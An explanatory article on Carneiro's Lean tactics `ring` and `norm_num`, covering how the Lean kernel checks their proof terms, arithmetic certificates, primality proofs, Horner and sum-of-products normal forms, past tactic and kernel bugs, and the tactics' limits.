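# Mario Carneiro's proof-automation tactics in Lean: ring, norm_num and relatives

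## How Lean checks a proof, and Carneiro's part in its tactics

`ring` and `norm_num` are programs that prove routine algebra and arithmetic in Lean, a proof assistant. Users write a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks every step, down to the axioms. `norm_num` handles statements about concrete numbers, such as 7/2 > 3, and `ring` handles identities between polynomials, such as the expansion of (a + b)². Mario Carneiro wrote or rewrote both, and several related programs, beginning in 2017 when he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University.

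Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Most of its mathematics is in a separate library, mathlib (Mathlib in the current version, Lean 4), which contains definitions, theorems and tools like `ring`. Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl began mathlib in 2017 by taking parts of Lean's core library and building on them separately. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) reported that mathlib grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines of code in its first two years. By Hales's count, it now has 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems and over 700 contributors.

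Formal proofs take a lot of work to write. Hales estimated that the one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems have since begun to write formal proofs too, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines in 11 days. Formal proofs take so much work partly because they have to justify steps no mathematician would bother to write down.

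### One identity, by hand and by `ring`

Watkins (2025), in *Maths in a Minute*, proves (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² on paper in six short lines, and then lists the laws that a Lean proof of it has to name. Mathlib has a theorem for each:

| Name in mathlib | Law |
|---|---|
| `pow_two` | x² = x · x |
| `mul_add` | x · (y + z) = x · y + x · z (distributivity) |
| `add_mul` | (y + z) · x = y · x + z · x (distributivity, from the other side) |
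| `mul_comm` | x · y = y · x (commutativity) |
| `add_assoc` | (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) (associativity) |
| `two_mul` | 2 · x = x + x |

The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", uses one of these laws to replace part of the statement still to be proved. A left-pointing arrow applies the law from right to left. The proof below follows a worked example in *Basics*, a chapter of an online Lean textbook, with the squares added. Each comment explains its line.

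```
example (a b : ℝ) : (a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2*(a*b) + b^2 := by
  rw [pow_two, pow_two, pow_two]  -- write all three squares as products
  rw [mul_add]                    -- distribute, giving (a + b)*a + (a + b)*b
  rw [add_mul, add_mul]           -- multiply out each of those two products
  rw [← add_assoc]                -- remove the bracket around the last two terms
  rw [add_assoc (a*a)]            -- bracket the two middle terms together
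  rw [mul_comm b a]               -- swap the factors, so the middle terms match
  rw [← two_mul]                  -- merge the matching terms into 2*(a*b)
```

The proof takes ten rewrites for an identity that schoolchildren learn, and two of them only move brackets. Lean parses a sum of four terms as ((w + x) + y) + z, so `two_mul` cannot apply to the two middle terms until `add_assoc` has grouped them together. Such a proof is also easy to get wrong. Watkins's printed Lean version uses `add_mul` once where Lean needs it twice, because a single rewrite expands (a + b) · a and leaves (a + b) · b unchanged. A human reader passes over the gap, but Lean would stop with an error a few lines later.

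With Carneiro's tactic the whole proof is one word:

```
example (a b : ℝ) : (a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2*a*b + b^2 := by ring
```

The bracketing no longer matters either. Lean reads `2*a*b` as (2 · a) · b, which would have cost the hand-written proof another step.

### From tactic to kernel

Lean finally checks a complete expression called the *proof term*, not either of these scripts. Its logic treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type, much as 3 is an expression of type "natural number". The theorem `mul_comm` proves in general that multiplication is commutative, and the expression `mul_comm b a` applies it to two particular numbers to prove that b · a = a · b. Lean reports this equation as the expression's type when a user asks for it. Longer proofs are larger expressions that apply theorems to the results of other theorems.

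Hardly anyone writes long proof terms directly. Instead, users call *tactics*, which are programs that build the terms for them. A tactic's job can be small, as with `rw`, or large, as with `ring`. Carneiro first wrote `ring` for Lean 3, where users could already program tactics in Lean itself. That is how a library maintained by mathematicians came to contain so much automation.

The *kernel* is the small program that checks the finished term. According to the manual *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it mainly infers the types of expressions, reduces expressions (unfolds definitions and computes), and decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. It also checks the declarations of new data types. Everything else in Lean, including editor support, notation and all tactics, is outside the kernel.

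When Lean processes `by ring`, it first translates the statement into the kernel's language. It then runs `ring`, which takes the two sides of the equation as data, looks for a chain of lemmas that leads from one to the other, and assembles the chain into a proof term. Lean passes this term and the statement to the kernel. Regardless of how `ring` found the term, the kernel works out its type, lemma by lemma, and compares it with the statement. If the two match, Lean records the theorem; otherwise the user gets an error.

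If a bug made `ring` drop the middle term and try to prove (a + b)² = a² + b², it would still have to produce a term whose type is that equation. At least one step in the term would have to use a lemma to justify something the lemma doesn't prove, and the kernel would reject the term at that step.

Bugs in `ring` have been harmless in this way. In June 2018 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a thread on the Lean community's chat, *how does tactic.ring work?* (Buzzard 2018), to report that `ring` could not prove d² + 2d + 1 = (d + 1)² for a natural number d. On a cubic identity in two variables it got stuck halfway, and he had to call the general simplifier `simp` and then `ring` a second time. Carneiro had not yet looked into the bug, and suggested adding type checks inside the tactic to find it. Buzzard lost some time, but the bug gave no reason to doubt earlier theorems proved with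 `ring`. A tactic is *sound* if it proves only true statements and *complete* if it proves every true statement of its kind. The kernel ensures soundness, which leaves tactic writers to worry about completeness and speed.

The argument covers accidental errors in tactics but not deliberate attacks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists "honest bugs" in tactics among the things the ordinary check guards against. But a tactic is a program that can do anything on the user's machine, and a malicious one could try to add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. For proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends a separate tool, comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, exports the term and checks it outside.

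### What the check leaves open

The kernel is itself a program, and in 2026 it had a serious bug. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI help, and Lean accepted it. According to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example on July 28 to a short proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. The bug was in how the kernel treated certain nested definitions of data types. A term from `ring` only applies lemmas and defines no data types, so an ordinary bug in `ring` would have been very unlikely to trigger it.

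A second checker helps, but it can have bugs of its own. According to the Lean Language Reference's release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the independent checker nanoda did not share the fault. However, nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Carneiro has also written a checker, which he describes in *Lean4Lean* (2026) as the first complete one for Lean 4 apart from the official kernel. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. Because he wrote it in Lean, he can also prove theorems about it, and he has done so for parts of it. The work has already exposed one soundness bug.

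The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms its proof depends on. Three are standard: a form of the axiom of choice, a principle that makes logically equivalent statements equal, and a rule for forming quotients. Any other name calls for a closer look. `sorryAx` means that someone left a gap in the proof with the placeholder `sorry`. A name containing `_native` means that Lean ran compiled code and accepted the result without checking it, so the compiler must also be correct. `ring` and `norm_num` do not rely on unchecked results of this kind.

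The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He states in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the definition, because defining a statement does not require proving it. Anyone who tried to prove this one would soon discover the mistake. A misstatement that happens to be true is worse, because Lean will accept its proof and only a person who reads the statement carefully will catch the error.

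### Who wrote the tactics

A complaint from Buzzard helped shape `norm_num`. Van Doorn (2020) reproduces the exchange in his slides, *Tactics in Lean*. On September 27, 2017, Buzzard posted six facts about real numbers, among them 6 + 9 = 15 and 7/2 > 3, and said he wanted such calculations to be trivial. On November 2, Carneiro announced that `norm_num` now proved them all, and added harder examples, including a comparison of a 24-digit number with a 26-digit one. Nine days later, Buzzard was using it to prove 0 < 1. The Lean 3 source file lists both Simon Hudon and Carneiro as authors.

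`ring` was in mathlib by Buzzard's thread in June 2018. Carneiro took its design from an earlier paper on the same problem for the proof assistant Coq, and he credited the paper at the top of his file. That year he also added `ring2`, an experimental variant that uses proof by reflection, in which the kernel does the computing. He meant it partly for timing the kernel. He also wrote `abel`, which does roughly what `ring` does, but for commutative groups, which have addition but no multiplication.

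Anne Baanen extended the family in November 2019 by submitting `ring_exp`, a tactic that handles variables in exponents, under the username Vierkantor. Rob Lewis commented on successive drafts and Carneiro was assigned to the request before it went into mathlib (Vierkantor, 2019, *A `ring_exp` tactic for dealing with exponents in rings*).

Until 2020, `norm_num` relied on a routine of the same name in Lean's core system, which mathlib's contributors could not easily alter. Change 2589 to mathlib, *feat(tactic/norm_num): new all-lean norm_num*, replaced that routine with one written wholly in Lean. Later that year, change 4820, *feat(tactic/norm_num): make norm_num extensible*, let anyone add new kinds of calculation to the tactic from a separate file. One reason for the change was that `norm_num` could test whether a number is prime, so its file depended on mathlib's file about primes, which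 therefore could not use `norm_num`. Change 4822, *refactor(tactic/norm_num): move norm_num extensions*, which Rob Lewis co-authored, turned the primality test into an extension and reversed the dependency.

Lean 4 does not run Lean 3 code, so the tactics had to be rewritten. Mathlib's documentation describes the core of the new `norm_num` as doing little except calling extensions, with even basic arithmetic in separate files. The new `ring` also works with variable exponents, so it covers what Baanen's tactic did. Carneiro is now a postdoc in computing science at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, according to Chalmers' *Mario Carneiro* page.

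## How norm_num calculates with numbers

According to Mathlib's documentation, `norm_num` supports addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, inverses, powers and remainders. It works over the natural numbers, integers, rationals, reals, complex numbers and some more general algebraic structures. It can prove A = B, A ≠ B, A < B or A ≤ B when A and B are expressions of this kind. It also handles divisibility and primality.

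```
example : (1/6 : ℝ) + 1/3 = 1/2 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℤ)^10 < 1025 := by norm_num
example : ¬ 7 ∣ 100 := by norm_num       -- 7 does not divide 100
example : Nat.Prime 8191 := by norm_num
```

The annotation `ℝ` makes the first line a statement about real numbers. `norm_num` proves Buzzard's example 7/2 > 3 for the reals, but the statement is false for the natural numbers, where Lean's division discards the remainder and 7/2 is 3.

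### What happens in a call

`norm_num` uses the machinery of Lean's simplifier, `simp`, to visit each part of an expression. At each part it looks for a matching *extension*, a small program that evaluates one kind of expression. The extension for a + b calls `norm_num` on a and on b, then combines the two results. Every extension returns a value and a proof that the expression equals it. For an equation or inequality, the value is `True` or `False`, and if it is `True`, the proof establishes the user's statement. `norm_num` also applies `simp`'s ordinary lemmas, while the variant `norm_num1` does only the arithmetic.

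The proofs that extensions return for numbers use three predicates, which Mathlib defines as follows:

| Predicate | Meaning | Structure it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `IsNat a n` | a equals the natural number n | addition, 0 and 1 |
| `IsInt a n` | a equals the integer n | a ring |
| `IsRat a n d` | d has an inverse, and a equals n times that inverse | a ring |

In each row, a belongs to the number system of the user's statement, such as the reals, while n and d are ordinary whole numbers. Any system with addition, 0 and 1 has its own version of each natural number. For example, its 3 is 1 + 1 + 1, and `IsNat a 3` means that a equals that element.

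Adding the elements that represent two natural numbers gives the element for their sum. Mathlib proves this once, for all suitable systems, as the lemma `isNat_add`. If a is the element for 2 and b is the element for 3, the lemma shows that a + b is the element for 5, using only the fact that 2 + 3 = 5 in the natural numbers. The same calculation works for real numbers, complex numbers and square matrices. `norm_num` therefore never has to calculate directly with real numbers, which would be difficult because Mathlib defines them through infinite sequences of rationals.

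Proving that two numbers differ takes an extra assumption. For example, 7 and 2 are equal in arithmetic modulo 5, so 7 ≠ 2 is false there. When a and b evaluate to different whole numbers, `norm_num` can conclude a ≠ b only if different whole numbers are always different elements of the number system, a property called characteristic zero.

### Adding 1/6 and 1/3

To prove 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, `norm_num` first evaluates the two fractions on the left. It gets `IsRat (1/6) 1 6` and `IsRat (1/3) 1 3`. To add them it uses the lemma `isRat_add` from Mathlib. With shorter names for the variables, the lemma concerns a = p/q and b = r/s, and it concludes that a + b = u/v if some natural number k satisfies two equations:

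- p · s + r · q = k · u
- q · s = k · v

The reason is the school method for adding fractions. The sum is (p · s + r · q)/(q · s), and cancelling k from the top and bottom leaves u/v. In the example the uncancelled sum is 9/18. The tactic finds k = 9, u = 1 and v = 2, and the kernel has to check only this arithmetic:

- 1 · 3 + 1 · 6 = 9 · 1
- 6 · 3 = 9 · 2

The second equation also shows that 2 has an inverse, which the definition of `IsRat` requires. Since 6 and 3 have inverses, so does 18, and therefore so does every factor of 18. The right-hand side of the original statement evaluates to `IsRat (1/2) 1 2`. Both sides now have numerator 1 and denominator 2, and another lemma proves them equal.

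The number k is a *certificate*, meaning data that takes some search to find but is quick to check. The tactic has to search for a common factor of 9 and 18, but the kernel only multiplies. The lemma doesn't require k to be the greatest common factor. With k = 3 the tactic would get 3/6, which is correct, but the proof would stall because 3/6 does not match the 1/2 on the other side. With k = 4 no whole number u satisfies the first equation. A bug in the search for k could therefore make `norm_num` fail, but could not make it prove a false sum.

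Mathlib now also has a version of the lemma for nonnegative fractions, `isNNRat_add`. It uses the same k and the same two equations but works in systems without subtraction.

### From binary digits to built-in arithmetic

Even 3 + 6 = 9 needs a proof, and in Lean 3 `norm_num` had to build one digit by digit. Lean 3 wrote numerals in binary with two functions, `bit0`, which doubles a number, and `bit1`, which doubles it and adds one. So 3 was `bit1 1`, and 6 was `bit0 (bit1 1)`. Using the lemmas in mathlib's *tactic.norm_num*, the proof of 3 + 6 = 9 goes like this:

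| Lemma | What it proves | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| `add_bit1_bit0` | 3 + 6 = 9, as (2 · 1 + 1) + 2 · 3 = 2 · 4 + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| `one_add` | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| `bit1_succ` | 3 + 1 = 4, as (2 · 1 + 1) + 1 = 2 · 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| `one_succ` | 1 + 1 = 2 | nothing |

norm_num added numbers in base two with the digit-by-digit method that children learn, using a lemma for every digit. A separate group of lemmas handled carries. Longer numbers needed longer proofs, and multiplication needed many additions. The routine that proved a + 1 = b did not check its input first, and according to its documentation it "may prove garbage instead of failing" if the equation was false. This was safe because the kernel would reject any invalid proof.

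In Lean 4, `norm_num` leaves these steps to the kernel. A natural number is still defined as either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 9 is zero with nine successors applied. Calculating in that form would be impractical for large numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* explains that the kernel instead stores numerals compactly and calculates with a fast library for large integers, usually GMP. It does this for addition, multiplication, powers, comparisons and greatest common divisors. When `isNat_add` requires 3 + 6 = 9, the proof term only has to state that both sides are equal by definition, which the kernel checks by adding 3 and 6.

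Relying on the kernel's built-in arithmetic enlarges the trusted core. If one of the built-in operations did not match its definition in Lean, the kernel could accept a false theorem, according to the manual. In Lean 3, `norm_num`'s proofs did not depend on fast arithmetic in the kernel. In Lean 4 they do, as does any other proof that makes the kernel calculate with large numbers.

### Extensions

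In the first version of the extension system, from 2020, an extension was a tactic that received an expression and either returned a number with a proof or failed. Failure meant that the extension did not handle that kind of expression, and `norm_num` moved on to the next one. According to the description of the mathlib change that introduced the system, this linear search could become slow if people added many extensions. The description also suggested that each extension register the functions it evaluates, so that `norm_num` could go straight to the right one.

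In Lean 4, programmers label each `norm_num` extension with patterns such as `_ + _` or `Nat.Prime _`, which Mathlib stores in a *discrimination tree*, an index that sorts expressions by shape. For `Nat.Prime 8191`, the index returns the primality extension, so `norm_num` doesn't have to try the one for addition.

Contributors have used the system for specialised mathematics. In 2022 a change to mathlib let `norm_num` compute the Jacobi symbol, a function from number theory. For a whole number a and an odd prime p, the symbol is 1 if a is a nonzero square modulo p, −1 if it is not a square, and 0 if p divides a. The general definition extends this to odd numbers that are not prime.

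mathlib's *feat(algebra/big_operators): `norm_num` plugin for list/multiset/finset prod/sum* did the same for finite sums and products. `simp` could already evaluate some of them, but the contributor considered `norm_num` much better suited to the large calculations that long sums produce. He or she was less sure that sums belonged in `norm_num` at all, and offered to make a separate tactic called `norm_bigop`.

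### Large primes

The primality extension can produce proofs that are correct but too big. It needs only one factorisation to prove that a number is composite, such as 23 · 89 = 2047 for 2¹¹ − 1. Proving that a number is prime requires ruling out every possible factor up to the square root, which the extension does by trial division. After checking that the number is odd, it tries 3, 5, 7 and so on, and each division adds a lemma around the proof so far. The prime 8191 takes 44 divisions, ending at 89 because the square of the next candidate, 91, is larger than 8191.

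For a 25-bit number, about 33 million, the same method takes nearly 2,900 divisions. According to Mathlib's documentation, beyond this size the proof is thousands of levels deep and seems to overflow the kernel's stack, the memory where it tracks nested steps. The search itself still works, so the documentation recommends a proof with less nesting. Some users reach a limit earlier. In Chew's (2024) thread, *Practical ways to prove Nat.Prime N*, Riccardo Brasca used `norm_num` to prove that 408643 is prime, while on Chew's computer it failed somewhere between six and seven digits.

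Chew wanted a small certificate instead, and PrimeCert, a library that Bhavik Mehta maintains with many contributions from Kenny Lau, now provides them. It uses a test named after the mathematician Henry Pocklington. To prove that N is prime, find a divisor F of N − 1 that is larger than √N and whose prime factors are all known. Then find a number a such that:

- aᴺ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and
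- for every prime p dividing F, the number a^((N−1)/p) − 1 has no common factor with N.

PrimeCert contains a Lean proof that, under these conditions, every prime factor of N leaves remainder 1 when divided by F. Such a factor must be larger than F, and so larger than √N. But a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so N must be prime.

For N = 31, the certificate is F = 2 · 3 and a = 3. F is large enough because it exceeds √31, which is about 5.6. Modulo 31, 3³⁰ is 1, 3¹⁵ is 30 and 3¹⁰ is 25. Subtracting 1 from the last two gives 29 and 24, neither of which has a common factor with 31. This proves that 31 is prime without any trial division of 31.

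Larger primes need a chain of certificates, since the primes that divide F need proofs too. The largest example in PrimeCert's introduction is a 60-digit prime. Its certificate lists six small primes and then four steps, using a variant of the test that works with a smaller F. PrimeCert has also proved the primality of 2²⁵⁵ − 19, a 77-digit number that is the basis of Curve25519, a widely used system in cryptography. When Butterley (2025) asked for a proof in *Primality proofs for primes related to EC crytography*, Lau posted one from PrimeCert about three hours later.

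The hard part is factorising enough of N − 1, which a script does outside Lean. The kernel then calculates the powers and common factors with its built-in arithmetic. In Spitters's thread *Discussion* (2025), Mehta reported that his own earlier version took under a second for all primes of around 50 digits and could handle specially chosen primes of around 400 digits. He expected a library for Coq (now called Rocq) to remain faster for large primes because it uses a more sophisticated kind of certificate.

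### Square roots and exponentials

`norm_num` can only produce rational numerical results. In *norm_num extensions*, Massot (October 2023) reported that the mathematician Terence Tao was disappointed by Lean's inability to estimate common functions. Tao's three examples were 2e − 2 ≤ 8(e − 2), 2√7 ≤ 7 and e^(4/e) ≤ 7. He could prove the first by supplying a lower bound for the exponential function himself. Massot thought `norm_num` should prove all three. Rob Lewis thought it was the wrong tool because the problems required approximation and `norm_num` evaluates expressions exactly. Carneiro had most of an `approx` tactic for Lean 3, but it had no usable interface, much of it still needed moving to Lean 4, and he had other priorities.

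People in the thread soon found proofs by hand. Joseph Myers squared both sides of the second inequality, which turns it into 28 ≤ 49. For the third, Arend Mellendijk used the inequality (1 − t/n)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ᵗ twice. Setting t = −1 and n = 6 gives e ≥ (7/6)⁶, or about 2.52, so 4/e is at most 8/5. Setting t = 8/5 and n = 5 gives an upper bound of about 6.88 for e^(8/5). `norm_num` did the fraction arithmetic in both steps, but Mellendijk had to choose the inequality and the values of n.

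`norm_num` can now evaluate some square roots. For example, Mathlib's *norm_num extension for Real.sqrt* evaluates √(9/4) as 3/2, and the proof only has to check 3 · 3 = 9 and 2 · 2 = 4. It cannot evaluate √7. In a thread by Rothgang (2025), *Simple computation with real numbers is painful*, `norm_num` made no progress on √2 · 2 = √8, written with powers of 1/2. Yury Kudryashov explained that an extension could not easily fix this because the answer is irrational, and that `norm_num` itself would need a redesign. An extension can return only a whole number, a fraction or a truth value, not an irrational number such as √2.

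Other tools now handle bounds. Zimmer (2023) presented a prototype in *New `by_approx` tactic for proving real inequalities* that tried closer and closer rational approximations and called `norm_num` many times for the final proof. The prototype was slow, and Rothgang (2025) reported in *Numeric estimates for logarithms* that in May 2025 it still depended on another change that had long been waiting for review.

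Alejandro Radisic's library LeanCert, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, goes much further. It uses *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range that contains it. For Tao's third example, e lies between 2.71 and 2.72, so 4/e lies between 1.470 and 1.477, and e^(4/e) lies between 4.34 and 4.39, well below 7. LeanCert supports exponentials, logarithms, square roots and trigonometric functions, and its introduction includes a proof of e < 3 that uses the single command `leancert`. Tao's examples use only operations that LeanCert supports, so a tactic can now attempt them without a hand-picked inequality.

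By default, LeanCert runs its check as compiled code, outside the kernel. An option runs the check only in the kernel, which can be much slower. In the thread that announced the library, *LeanCert* (Radisic 2026), Radisic explained that he chose this default because reducing fractions to lowest terms took too long in deep calculations. Mirek Olšák replied that a proof needs a common divisor but doesn't have to show that it is the greatest one. `isRat_add` uses the same shortcut. Radisic had already added arithmetic with fractions whose denominators are powers of two, which avoids the problem.

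Tao has since approved LeanCert for a project that formalises results about the distribution of prime numbers (*LeanCert imported*, Tao 2026). Yongxi Lin, a contributor to the project, used a LeanCert tactic to prove e⁵⁹ + 5 ≤ 11325 · 10²². The project keeps some of the heaviest LeanCert calculations outside its main files, because they would take too long to check with every build.

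## How ring proves polynomial identities

`norm_num` proves 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 by evaluating each side to a number. An expression with variables, such as (a + b)², has no single value, so `ring` rewrites each side of the equation in a *normal form*, a standard way of writing expressions that makes equal polynomials identical. It also builds a proof that each side equals its normal form. If sides s and t have the same normal form c, `ring` uses Mathlib's lemma `of_eq` to deduce s = t from s = c and t = c.

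`ring` normalises subexpressions first. To normalise s + t, it normalises s to s′ and t to t′, then adds the two normal forms to get c. The lemma `add_congr` combines the three results s = s′, t = t′ and s′ + t′ = c into s + t = c. Mathlib has similar lemmas for products, powers and the other operations, and the finished proof term is a tree of these lemmas.

Most of these lemmas hold in any *commutative semiring*, a number system where addition and multiplication obey the usual laws, including commutativity, but subtraction may not exist. The natural numbers, the integers, the reals and polynomials are all examples. Where negatives exist, `ring` handles s − t as s + (−t).

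Any part of the expression that `ring` cannot take apart becomes an *atom*, which it treats as a variable. In sin t + sin t = 2 · sin t, the atom is sin t, and the proof would work for any other number in its place. Buzzard similarly noted that d² + 2d + 1 = (d + 1)², for an integer d, is a general fact about polynomials and does not depend on anything specific to the integers.

### Horner form

Carneiro's Lean 3 version stored polynomials in *Horner form*. The Coq paper behind its design was by Benjamin Grégoire and Assia Mahboubi, according to the documentation page mathlib's *tactic.ring*. A polynomial in Horner form is either a constant or an expression

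a · xⁿ + b

where x is an atom, n is a positive whole number, and a and b are themselves in Horner form. For example,

x¹⁰⁰ + 3x² + 7 = (1 · x⁹⁸ + 3) · x² + 7.

The terms containing x are x¹⁰⁰ and 3x², and the highest power of x that divides both is x². `ring` factors out x², leaving 7 as the constant term. The same step rewrites the other factor, x⁹⁸ + 3, as 1 · x⁹⁸ + 3.

Three rules make the form a · xⁿ + b unique. The atoms have a fixed order, and x must be the earliest one in the polynomial. The remainder b must not contain x. The exponent n must be as large as possible. With several atoms, a and b can contain the later ones. If x comes before y, then 3x³y + x + y becomes (3x²y + 1) · x + y, and the expression in parentheses becomes (3y) · x² + 1.

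Horner form skips zero coefficients. A plain list of coefficients would be simpler, but it would need 101 entries for x¹⁰⁰ + 3x² + 7, 98 of them zero. Buzzard pointed out that multiplying x¹⁰⁰ by itself could take 10,000 steps with such a list.

To add two polynomials that start with the same atom, `ring` compares their exponents. If n is larger than m, it takes out the smaller power:

(a₁ · xⁿ + b₁) + (a₂ · xᵐ + b₂) = (a₁ · xⁿ⁻ᵐ + a₂) · xᵐ + (b₁ + b₂)

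mathlib has a lemma for this case, one for n smaller than m, and one for equal exponents.

### The bug of June 2018

The bug behind Buzzard's failed proofs was in this addition step. `ring` normalised b₁ + b₂ but not the new leading coefficient, a₁ · xⁿ⁻ᵐ + a₂. That coefficient has the shape of a Horner form with a₂ as the remainder, but it isn't always a valid one, because a₂ can contain x and a remainder must not.

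A small example is the sum of x³ and x² + x. In Horner form, x³ is 1 · x³ + 0 and x² + x is (1 · x + 1) · x + 0. The smaller exponent is 1, so the faulty rule gives

x³ + (x² + x) = (1 · x² + (1 · x + 1)) · x.

The equation is true, but the remainder inside the outer bracket is 1 · x + 1, which contains x. If the user brackets the sum as (x³ + x²) + x, the same rule gives the correct form, ((1 · x + 1) · x + 1) · x. The two results differ as expressions, so a `ring` with this bug could not prove x³ + (x² + x) = (x³ + x²) + x, whose two sides differ only in their brackets.

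Carneiro found the cause and fixed it within two hours of joining Buzzard's thread. He wrote that the theorem was "not wrong" but didn't normalise as it should. The corrected `ring` adds a₁ · xⁿ⁻ᵐ and a₂ as a separate problem and uses the normalised result as the leading coefficient. The lemmas in mathlib now require a proof of that addition.

Every equation `ring` built was true, so the kernel had nothing to reject, and the bug cost only completeness.

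Mathlib's *fix(tactic/ring_exp): `X^(2^3) = X^8` not `X^6`* describes a later bug in `ring_exp`, Baanen's tactic for variable exponents. The tactic kept the correct expression for X^(2³) but recorded its exponent internally as 6, because it multiplied 2 by 3 instead of raising 2 to the third power. When adding X^(2³) to X⁶, it would therefore have treated them as like terms and tried to merge them, which could have led to a false equation. The kernel would have rejected the attempt, since the first term is X⁸.

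### Variable exponents

Horner form needs exponents that are concrete numbers. `ring` can subtract 2 from 100, but it cannot compare n with 3 when n is a variable. Carneiro's Lean 3 tactic therefore could not prove 2 · 2ⁿ · b = b · 2ⁿ⁺¹, which mathlib's *tactic.ring_exp* gives as the motivating example for Baanen's tactic. A rule rewriting xⁿ⁺¹ as x · xⁿ would handle this equation, but it would also expand x¹⁰⁰ into a hundred factors.

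Baanen replaced Horner form with sums of products of powers, which is how people usually write an expanded polynomial. The Lean 4 `ring` adopted this design, as Mellendijk (2026), in *A Lean Tactic for Normalizing Expressions in an Algebra over a Ring*, explains. It represents expressions with three types of data:

| Type | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `ExSum` | 0, or an `ExProd` plus another `ExSum` | x² · y · 3 + z · 5 + 0 |
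| `ExProd` | a nonzero constant, or a power of an `ExBase` times another `ExProd` | x² · y · 3 |
| `ExBase` | an atom, or a sum that has a variable exponent | x, or the a + b in (a + b)ⁿ |

Exponents can contain variables because `ring` puts them in normal form too. In this form, every product ends in a constant and every sum ends in 0, so a lone atom x becomes x¹ · 1 + 0.

The types also prevent some programming mistakes. The first term of an `ExSum` has to be an `ExProd`, so Lean will not compile code that puts another sum there. But the types do not enforce the order of terms and factors, so the tactic has to sort them itself. According to the documentation page *ring tactic*, it orders atoms by their first appearance in the expression. A sorting error would give one polynomial two normal forms, as the 2018 bug did.

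The expansion of (a + b)² shows how `ring` merges like terms. Multiplying out gives a², a · b, b · a and b². `ring` sorts the factors of b · a, so both middle terms become a · b · 1. It then uses a lemma that says:

if p + q = r, then xᵉ · p + xᵉ · q = xᵉ · r.

Each use of the lemma removes one shared factor from the front, until only the constants remain. `norm_num` proves 1 + 1 = 2. The lemma then gives b · 1 + b · 1 = b · 2, and a second use gives a · b · 1 + a · b · 1 = a · b · 2. If the constants add up to 0, as in xy + (−xy), a different lemma removes the term. Sorting brings the middle terms together automatically, whereas the user had to find the moves to do this in the hand-written proof at the start.

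For 2 · 2ⁿ · b = b · 2ⁿ⁺¹, `ring` treats 2ⁿ as a power with base 2 and exponent n. Suppose its ordering puts 2ⁿ before b. Leaving out the 1s and 0s that the full form contains, the steps are:

| Expression | Normal form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 · 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ · 2 | constants go last |
| 2 · 2ⁿ · b | 2ⁿ · b · 2 | b goes before the constant |
| 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ · 2 | xᵐ⁺ᵏ = xᵐ · xᵏ |
| b · 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ · b · 2 | 2ⁿ goes before b |

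Both sides become 2ⁿ · b · 2, which completes the proof. The base can also be a sum, as in the Mathlib example (a + b)ⁿ⁺² = (a² + b² + ab + ba) · (a + b)ⁿ. `ring` splits the left side into (a + b)ⁿ · (a + b)² and expands only the square. When the exponent is a number, `ring` expands the power by repeated squaring, so x⁵ becomes x² · x² · x.

### What ring does not prove

`ring` is incomplete when exponents contain variables. It cannot prove 2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ, because it writes the left side as a power of 2 and keeps the right side as a power of 4. According to Mathlib's documentation, nobody had needed this feature yet. In November 2024, Yaël Dillies posted a case from a real project, 2²ᵐ · 8ᵐ = 32ᵐ, in the thread *ring failure* (Massot 2022). Updates can also break working proofs. Dillies (2025), in *ring regression in v4.19.0-rc2*, reported that `ring` had stopped proving (ε/2)ⁿ = εⁿ/2ⁿ for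 a rational number ε. It apparently treated the division by 2 as the coefficient 1/2 on the left but as an atom on the right.

In *(In)completeness of ring_exp*, Sakaguchi (2022) found that `ring_exp` could not prove a harder identity, (a · (b + c))ⁿ = aⁿ · (b + c)ⁿ. The tactic expanded a · (b + c) into ab + ac and then had no rule for a sum with a variable exponent. Lean 4's `ring` has the same gap, since it splits a power only when the base is a single product. Baanen saw no easy fix, and Carneiro thought a procedure to settle every identity of this kind would be "technically challenging at best and provably impossible at worst". Sakaguchi had hoped for a complete method before writing a Coq version, because he would have to prove the program correct and did not want to redo that proof after every change.

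Other limits are deliberate. `ring` proves a − a = 0 but not a/a = 1, because Lean defines 0/0 as 0, which makes the second equation false when a = 0. To cancel the fraction, `ring` would need a proof that a ≠ 0, and it does not search for one.

`ring` also ignores hypotheses, the assumptions that a user has made about the variables. The tactic guide *ring*, on Imperial College London's mathematics site, gives the example of proving x² = y⁴ from the assumption x = y². The user has to substitute first:

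```
example (x y : ℝ) (h : x = y^2) : x^2 = y^4 := by
  rw [h]    -- the statement to prove is now (y^2)^2 = y^4
  ring
```

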